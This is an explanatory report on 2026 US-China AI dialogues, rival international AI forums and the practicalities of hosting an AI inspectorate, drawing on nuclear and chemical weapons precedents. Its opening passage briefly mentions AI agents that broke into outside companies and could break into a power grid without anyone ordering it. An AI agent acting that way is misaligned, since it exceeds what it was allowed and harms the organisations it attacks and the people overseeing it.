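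The case for an incident channel is fairly strong. Suppose AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid without anyone ordering it, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July. The government responsible would need a fast and believable way to explain that this was not an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires the two sides to accept that they share a vulnerability, but not to trust each other first. He suggested named points of contact, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents.

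Most of this was still missing when the leaders went home. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the mechanism was not yet operating in mid-November, and communication still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly. Even a working channel would do little for verification, because each government would report on itself and nobody would check the reports.

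### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set modest aims for the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in his speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at Kylin Villa, a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The United States did not immediately publish its own account. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", though he had resisted guardrails in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and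 Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific on television that day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

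In September the two governments promised to hold the dialogue's next exchange by the end of November. News reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but mention no separate session of technical officials, so the summit itself may have been that exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts expect a meeting focused largely on appearances, most likely resulting in an extension of the trade truce that expires on 10 January.

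### Two accounts of each meeting

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A fact sheet with nothing on AI | A new government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", an incident channel and an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and a human role in major military operations | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI under human control |

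The American and Chinese accounts came closest in September, when they matched almost word for word except in what they called the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese list used "AI" throughout. That difference matters little. The one after Shenzhen is more serious, because the Americans described a rule about military operations and the Chinese account described a general principle.

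Loose wording has caused trouble before. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking if it was intended to give their companies a commercial advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, considers that agreement unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel expects similar problems with words such as "secure" and "controllable". An American official may take them to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official may take them to mean protecting China's technology from foreigners.

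An incident channel can work with somewhat vague terms because a caller can explain what has happened, but a limit on training would need precise ones. If the two governments published different definitions of a training run, or different rules on whether chips rented abroad count towards the total, an inspector would have no agreed rule to apply.

They also differ on what the talks are for. After Shenzhen, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, concluded in the Global Times article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. This aim is compatible with sharing safety tests, but much harder to reconcile with a limit that would bind the leading country.

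### Which topics former negotiators think could work

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled two groups of experts. One had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was involved in "track II" talks on AI safety, which are unofficial meetings between experts who cannot commit their governments. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on how likely a government dialogue was to make meaningful progress on them and how much they mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

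Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about what was possible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, where the Lima understanding already existed. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the world's computing depends on. The track II experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

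When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that AI helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- the use of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

In the first three, the danger comes mainly from third parties, so neither government has to restrain itself very much. A limit on frontier training would require that restraint. Kimmel is sceptical of proposals that would have both countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He argues that China may see them as a hidden attempt to contain it, and that treaties are unlikely in the near term. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable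 future".

The poll records the opinions of people Kimmel selected, and each group is probably biased. Diplomats who watched earlier dialogues collapse may expect every new one to collapse too. People who take part in unofficial AI talks probably believe in them. The former officials know more about how such talks fail, so their low scores are hard to dismiss, but most of their experience predates models like Mythos.

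Unofficial talks have continued while the official channel started and stopped. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counts twelve track II dialogues between China and the West. R. David Edelman, interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in one on AI and national security. The interview covers shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, which overlap with topics that scored well in Kimmel's poll. Experts in such meetings could work out what a chip declaration might contain before either government was ready to discuss one officially.

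### Whether the venue made a difference

The choice of city explains little of this record. Geneva hosted the AI session that stalled in May 2024. A year later it hosted trade talks that ended in the first joint US-China statement on trade in many years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). The two countries reached their agreements on AI when their presidents met, whether in a third country (Lima) or in one of their own (Washington). The summits themselves may not have produced the agreements, since officials often bargain beforehand and leave the announcement to their leaders.

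Governments have nevertheless fought hard over venues. After President Lyndon Johnson offered peace talks on 31 March 1968, the United States and North Vietnam argued for about a month over where to hold them. Hanoi proposed Phnom Penh and then Warsaw. Washington objected to Warsaw, a communist capital where its South Vietnamese ally had no embassy, and suggested Geneva and a long list of other cities. They settled on Paris. A later dispute over the shape of the table lasted until January 1969, because the seating would show whether the communist guerrillas of South Vietnam counted as a separate party. The peace agreement came four years later. Both disputes were about who had standing to negotiate, and choosing Paris did not settle that.

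American and Soviet negotiators found an easier way in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969. They alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for seven sessions, so they did not have to agree on a single site. But much of the important bargaining happened elsewhere. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, privately negotiated some of the hardest questions with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and the leaders signed the agreements in Moscow in 1972. The 2026 summits between the United States and China have also alternated, but between American and Chinese cities.

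Meeting at home might still help the host. In a 2011 experiment by Graham Brown and Markus Baer, pairs of students bargained over the price of coffee, one as buyer and one as seller. One student in each pair first made an office their own, and the other arrived as a visitor. The hosts tended to get better prices, and the visitors' lower confidence appeared to explain part of the gap.

Diplomacy is very different from the students' negotiation. They haggled over a single price, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and could settle without anyone's permission. Bessent and He Lifeng bring staff, answer to presidents and can return to a question later. Feeling nervous in someone else's building is unlikely to change a position that their government has approved. Alternating the venue should roughly cancel out any small home advantage.

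A host clearly gains the chance to make symbolic gestures. Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. He also chose a villa where his father once recovered from illness, in the city where the chipmaker Huawei has its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the warmth as a strategy for slowing new American chip controls. The warm welcome did not stop the US rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on the day the two men met.

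A venue can also make it easier for the right people to attend. The Geneva meeting lacked experts in testing models, and Asia Society argues that any serious effort will need the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has most of the American government's expertise in that work. A session held near the main AI laboratories could also draw on company engineers. But moving the meeting would not change the fact that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models, or that CAISI cannot order a company to do anything.

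Insulating the talks from other disputes is harder. At a summit, AI competes for time with Taiwan, tariffs and Iran. A separate meeting in a quiet city should help, but export controls still took over the one in Geneva. Kimmel recommends leaving chips to the economic channels, a proposal that would be more convincing if the same people didn't run both those channels and the AI talks. A crisis can also halt talks wherever they are held. When the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, along with talks on climate change.

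The incident channel does not need a host city, but it works only if someone is willing to answer. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone line set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

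## Which organisation should house the rules

A dialogue between the United States and China leaves out more than 190 other countries and has no staff to run an agreement. Several multilateral forums could bring in more countries, but none has the power to inspect a data centre. The forums' sponsors are also competing to set the rules for frontier AI.

The United Nations set up two bodies on AI in 2025. China has founded an organisation in Shanghai called WAICO, and a series of AI summits has moved from country to country since 2023. In September 2026 Finland and Norway asked UN members to consider creating a new institution, and in November France gathered its own group of governments and companies.

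| Forum | Members | How it decides | Location | Role in verification | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All 193 UN members in the Dialogue, 40 experts on the Panel | States discuss, experts write reports | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | None | Open to all, but the US voted against the Panel |
| WAICO | 37 states | A Council of members | Shanghai | None announced | US, Britain, Japan, India, all EU members |
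| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | A new host each time, Geneva in 2027 | None | US and Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 |
| Finland-Norway call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Leaders endorse a statement | Launched in New York | Asks states to explore an institution that could enable it | US, China, Britain, France |
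| Paris Call | Six states, plus companies and civil society groups | Participants endorse a statement | A video meeting convened by France | Lists it as an urgent aim | China, while the US, Britain and Japan took part without signing |

### The two UN bodies

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting open to every member state. The Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its co-chairs include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

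Neither body can make rules. The General Assembly also restricted both to non-military AI, which would complicate a limit on training, because one data centre can serve both civilian and military customers. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. Governments could act sooner through a General Assembly resolution, which any member can propose at any time. The United States introduced the first one on AI, and China followed with one of its own.

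General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone. The Security Council, which held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, can bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. Washington and Beijing would therefore still both have to consent to any binding limit passed there.

The UN may be better suited to narrower work. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further in a speech published by the United Nations, asking for common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Shared methods would help any future verifier, including one outside the UN.

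### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its permanent headquarters. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and most are developing countries. A Chinese estimate puts the 37 members' share of the world's population at nearly half, but adding up national figures gives about 40%.

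China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is therefore not a UN body, although Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

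A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. In August SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The Council's voting rule could determine how much control China has. If decisions need consensus, China can block any rule. If a simple majority of the current members is enough, China needs the votes of 18 others to pass a rule and could be outvoted.

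WAICO's three priorities are helping poorer countries build AI skills, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work. None of these involves inspections. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. A more basic problem for a limit on frontier training is that China is the only member with a large frontier AI industry. WAICO could still help bring in members that house data centres, such as Malaysia, but the United States is unlikely to accept limits written by an organisation in Shanghai that it has not joined.

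### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model.

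The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment and less on danger. US Vice President JD Vance attended, along with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that set no limits on developers. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

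Washington and Beijing have both attended these summits and have twice signed the same text, which is more than WAICO can offer. But the series has no permanent staff, and each host sets a new agenda. Governments could announce a limit on training at a summit, but they would need another organisation to administer it.

### The Finland-Norway call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal at UN headquarters, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available in full on the Finnish president's website. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "build on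 existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two people signed at the launch. They were von der Leyen and leaders or foreign ministers of these 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
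- **Asia, the Middle East and Oceania:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa and North America:** Canada, Kenya and South Africa

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia did not sign either, so the call began without any permanent member of the Security Council. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names Japan and India as absent AI powers. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI computing power, which would leave the signatories with 18% at most. The call remains open to other leaders.

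Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the more cautious text of the call, UN members need only "explore" the idea. An institution that can "enable" verification might send its own inspectors or only help governments check each other. It could convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but nothing in the text would let it stop a training run. Hindustan Times noted that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The thresholds would measure capability, which is harder to check than computing power.

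Guterres welcomed the call the same day and repeated its request to UN members almost word for word, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) shows. He also welcomed the Scientific Panel's first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, which was released that day. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the Panel. His support gives the idea some standing inside the UN, but only member states can create the institution, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

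Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, researchers and company executives by video, and the meeting produced a declaration on AI safety. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Finland-Norway call among the efforts that laid the groundwork, and verification among the areas that urgently need results. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain, Japan and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign.

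The Paris Call's one advantage over the September appeal is that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. The developers agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

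### What Washington and Beijing say about global rules

American officials argue that international control would slow a valuable technology and that the UN has no right to impose it. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Fast Company (2025) described this as a break with the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Scientific Panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

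Trump repeated the objection at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. In September he had written that his own leadership and regulatory powers were protection enough, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

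The American position reflects a reasonable concern. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so a global cap would restrict it more than any other country, and rivals with a vote could use the rules to slow it down. But US domestic authority cannot stop a dangerous training run in China. And a high compute threshold would not amount to control of AI in general, since it would affect only the few companies that can afford training runs above it.

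Chinese officials present their case as one of fairness. When Li Qiang proposed WAICO, he warned that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that China supported a central role for the UN. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably referring to American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds.

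In Shenzhen in November, Xi made a narrower appeal for China and the United States to coordinate on safety. China can bargain directly with Washington and still support the UN in public. Its absence from the Finland-Norway call is harder to reconcile with its praise for the UN, because the signatories proposed an institution that UN members would create. One possible reason for its absence is that the signatories also asked for independent evaluators with real access to companies' models, which would be in tension with WAICO's emphasis on national sovereignty.

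### Why states pick different forums

Political scientists call this behaviour forum shopping. When several organisations could handle a subject, a government favours the one whose membership and voting rules suit it. In the 1980s, for example, the United States wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyright, but developing countries were numerous enough to resist this at the UN agency responsible. American negotiators took the subject to the world trade talks, where they could offer access to the American market and threaten to restrict it. The talks produced a binding agreement that took effect in 1995.

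The same incentives apply to AI. In the General Assembly, the United States has one vote in 193, about 0.5%, despite its lead in computing power. WAICO's members together have 19%. In a two-country dialogue, either side can block anything. This helps explain why American officials prefer the dialogue and why China, which can often count on support from developing countries, speaks well of the UN.

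Other governments have favoured forums in which they have a special role. France convened the Paris Call. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency, according to Stanciuc. Smaller countries can support more than one initiative, as Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have done by joining WAICO and signing the Finland-Norway call.

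A forum that suits a government is of little use if the other necessary parties stay away. Suppose China values a limit drafted at the UN twice as much as one drafted with the United States alone, because it would have more allies at the UN, but neither is worth anything to China unless the United States joins. If China had to choose, it would do better at the UN only if the chance of a UN treaty that the United States joins were more than half the chance that two-country talks succeed. If the talks had a one-in-five chance, the UN would need better than one in ten. These numbers are invented, but Trump's statements suggest that the UN's chance is very low at present. It might rise under a later president.

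Forum shopping also has drawbacks for everyone. If WAICO, the G20 and a UN institution each defined a frontier training run differently, a company could comply with one organisation's rules while breaking another's. Governments could also answer criticism in one forum by pointing to their cooperation in a weaker one.

### Starting small or including everyone

The main argument for starting with just the United States and China is that they hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Two governments also have fewer conflicting demands to reconcile. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, expected little from the September summit but argued that talks between the two could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later.

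Supporters of universal membership reply that training can move to countries outside the treaty. Such a country could easily have the about 10,700 advanced chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in nine months, and Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. The two governments could restrict chip sales to countries that refused to join. That might work for a time, since the United States and its partners control most of the supply, but it would make the treaty look like an arrangement to keep everyone else behind.

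Fairness and shared danger are also arguments for including many countries. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which proposes a broad treaty, argues that misuse and loss of control could harm people across borders, so governments may be unable to protect their own citizens without cooperating. It adds that cooperation is needed to share the benefits of AI widely. A country with no frontier developers has little reason to help enforce a limit if it gets nothing in return.

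The main objection to universal talks is that they are slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable. Stricter enforcement could begin sooner, but it would not reassure the US and Chinese governments about what each other's developers were doing.

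Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for the objection. In 1996 India blocked a ban on all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. This got around India's veto but could not make states join. The treaty has still not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

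A small group has sometimes moved much faster. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of earlier talks. They opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere. The three governments avoided the hardest verification problem by leaving out underground tests, which were difficult to tell apart from earthquakes. No part of a limit on AI training would be as easy to verify as the 1963 ban, so the Moscow talks are a poor guide to how long negotiations would take.

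The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer model for combining the two approaches. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on access to peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament talks. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and almost every country eventually joined, though France and China did not join until 1992.

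An AI agreement could follow the same order, with the United States and China settling the threshold and the basic checks before other countries negotiated their terms for joining. Those countries would probably ask for access to computing power and advanced models. The signatories of the Finland-Norway call already insist that oversight should not widen the gap in who benefits from AI, and WAICO offers its members training and technology. The United States and China would have to decide early how much to share, because countries that had no part in drafting the limit would have little other reason to accept inspectors.

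## What a host country provides and controls, and which countries are candidates

A permanent body to run a limit on frontier training would need offices, laboratories and secure computers in some country, whichever forum writes the limit. The host would promise not to interfere with the body, but it would still control the border, the power supply and the streets outside. The United States and China would each want to know whether the host might use that control against them, or let the other do so.

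### What a host promises

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international body and its host country. It lists what the host must provide and which of the host's laws do not apply inside the headquarters. A good model for AI is the Dutch agreement with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check compliance with the worldwide ban on those weapons. The text that OPCW (1997) approved includes provisions on matters ranging from secret codes to snow removal.

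| Subject | What the Netherlands agreed to | What a similar promise would do for AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Dutch officials need the Director-General's permission to enter, except in an emergency such as a fire | Keep the host's police away from monitoring equipment |
| Archives and samples | Nobody may search or seize them, wherever they are | Protect chip logs and other data that inspectors bring back |
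| Communications | The OPCW may use codes, couriers and sealed bags without special permission | Let inspectors send encrypted reports |
| Travel | Delegates, staff and experts may come and go "whatever their nationality" | Let Americans and Chinese work in one building |
| Imports | Dutch import and export restrictions do not apply to official goods | Let the body bring in chips for testing |
| Lawsuits | Dutch courts cannot hear cases about official work, apart from accidents and injuries | Stop a company from suing over an unwelcome finding |
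| Services | Electricity and communications get the priority of an essential government agency | Keep servers running in a shortage |

The OPCW can also make its own rules for the building. If Dutch law conflicts with one of them, the OPCW's rule applies until the two sides settle the dispute. In return, the OPCW must not shelter anyone the Dutch police want to arrest. An AI inspectorate with the same power could forbid its staff to hand over encryption keys, which police in some countries can demand.

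A headquarters agreement binds only the host. It gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, so the main treaty would have to guarantee that access. The exemption from import rules likewise lifts only Dutch restrictions, so an American chip bound for a laboratory in The Hague could still need an American export licence.

### When the host keeps delegates out

The United Nations has had a comparable agreement with the United States since 1947. The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?* (2026) sets out the main terms. US authorities may not impede member states' representatives travelling to UN headquarters, regardless of relations between the governments, and must issue any visas promptly and free of charge. But the US government maintains that it can deny visas for reasons of security, terrorism or foreign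 policy.

In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. In its resolution of 30 November, *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), the Assembly called the refusal a violation of the headquarters agreement. The American mission answered the next day that it saw "no basis for changing our decision", according to a United Nations report of the same title. On 2 December the Assembly voted by 154 to 2, with only the United States and Israel against, to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva from 13 to 15 December. Arafat gave his speech there.

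The Assembly got around its host in eleven days because a debate needs little more than a hall and interpreters, and the UN already had both in Geneva. An AI inspectorate would find it much harder to leave because it might have sealed laboratories and years of confidential records, and its inspections could stop while it moved.

The United States still uses this power. In September 2026 it refused visas to Palestinian leaders for the second year in a row. One of its stated reasons was the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel at international courts (Lee, 2026, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*). A host can therefore use a visa to punish a government for its actions at another institution. In May, Russia complained that its deputy foreign minister had not received a visa for a Security Council meeting under China's presidency (Aydogan, 2026,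 *Russia slams 'egregious' disrespect of US denying deputy foreign minister visa*). Iran's leaders got visas in September, but with restrictions on where they could travel and what they could buy.

China would have good reason to reject New York as the seat of an inspectorate, and the United States could make the same objection to Shanghai. A rival government acting as host could obstruct the inspectorate without refusing anyone entry, by delaying visas for two or three chip specialists and citing administrative problems.

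### Protection from spies, including the host's own

The Netherlands also promised to protect the OPCW's building, which in April 2018 required counterintelligence as well as police. Four Russian military intelligence officers flew in on diplomatic passports, rented a car and parked it at a hotel next door. The boot contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation on 13 April and put the four men on a plane to Moscow. The Dutch government made the case public that October, and Russia denied any wrongdoing.

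An AI inspectorate would be an even more tempting target, because its files could contain companies' training methods as well as evidence of compliance. The host would need an intelligence service good enough to catch American, Chinese and Russian spies, and a government willing to expose them. It is hard for one country to meet both requirements. The Dutch did well partly because they work closely with Britain, and China might doubt that a country with such ties would expose an American operation.

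The host's own intelligence service could also be a problem. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and, for many years, West German intelligence secretly owned it. Many customers trusted the company partly because it was Swiss. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign involvement since 1993. An inspectorate in any country would therefore have to choose its own encryption and let experts from both powers examine it.

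### How The Hague won the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Hague won the OPCW's seat in 1992 against stiff competition from Geneva and Vienna, according to *A legacy built over centuries*, the city's own history of its international role. The signatory states attached the Dutch offer to their *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, which set up the body that prepared the organisation's launch. The offer included:

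- a free office building for up to 200 people for as long as five years
- up to 18,000 square metres in a new tower afterwards, with three years free of rent and then a guaranteed price of $250 per square metre
- a free conference room for about 170 delegations for up to eight years
- free access to a Dutch laboratory's database for identifying chemicals
- free training for 100 to 150 future inspectors, mainly from developing countries.

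The laboratory also offered to analyse samples and calibrate equipment at cost. This was probably more useful to a new inspectorate than the carpets and parking spaces that were also part of the Dutch offer, because the inspectorate could start work before building its own laboratory.

The resolution required the headquarters agreement to follow these promises, so the Netherlands could not easily weaken them once it had been chosen as host. The Chemical Weapons Convention names The Hague as the OPCW's seat, so moving the organisation would take an amendment, which any member could block by voting against it. This makes it harder for a rival city to attract the OPCW with a better offer, but it would also make it hard to leave if some members no longer accepted the Netherlands as host.

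An AI inspectorate would benefit more from a host that offered computing power than from one that offered a building. At $250 per square metre, the whole tower would have cost $4.5 million a year at 1992 prices, assuming the price was annual. If the inspectorate's laboratory needed 1,000 advanced chips to repeat samples of training work, at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, excluding networking and electricity, and the laboratory would have to replace them every few years.

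Countries may compete to host an agency that is never created. Geneva and The Hague competed for an agency to enforce the ban on biological weapons, and the Swiss offered several "sweeteners", according to Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to become home of new biological weapons agency*. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement that would have created the agency, and the negotiations collapsed.

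### How Geneva lost a meeting

A host can also lose its standing with one side long after the parties choose it. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, created a commission to deal with practical problems. It was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions. bne IntelliNews' *New START missile treaty suspended as tensions escalate between Russia and US* reported that Switzerland had frozen 7.5 billion francs of Russian assets by April.

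That November, the two governments planned to meet in Cairo for their first commission meeting since the invasion. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow no longer saw Switzerland as neutral enough, according to Rappler (2022). The meeting was due to open on 29 November, but Russia postponed it the day before. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022) reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine. The meeting never took place, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

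Moving the talks to Cairo met the objection to Switzerland but did not settle the larger dispute. Inspections would have been one of the main subjects. Russia had blocked them in August, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, which American officials denied. Inspectors may need to cross several countries to reach a site, and a headquarters agreement with one host does not bind the others.

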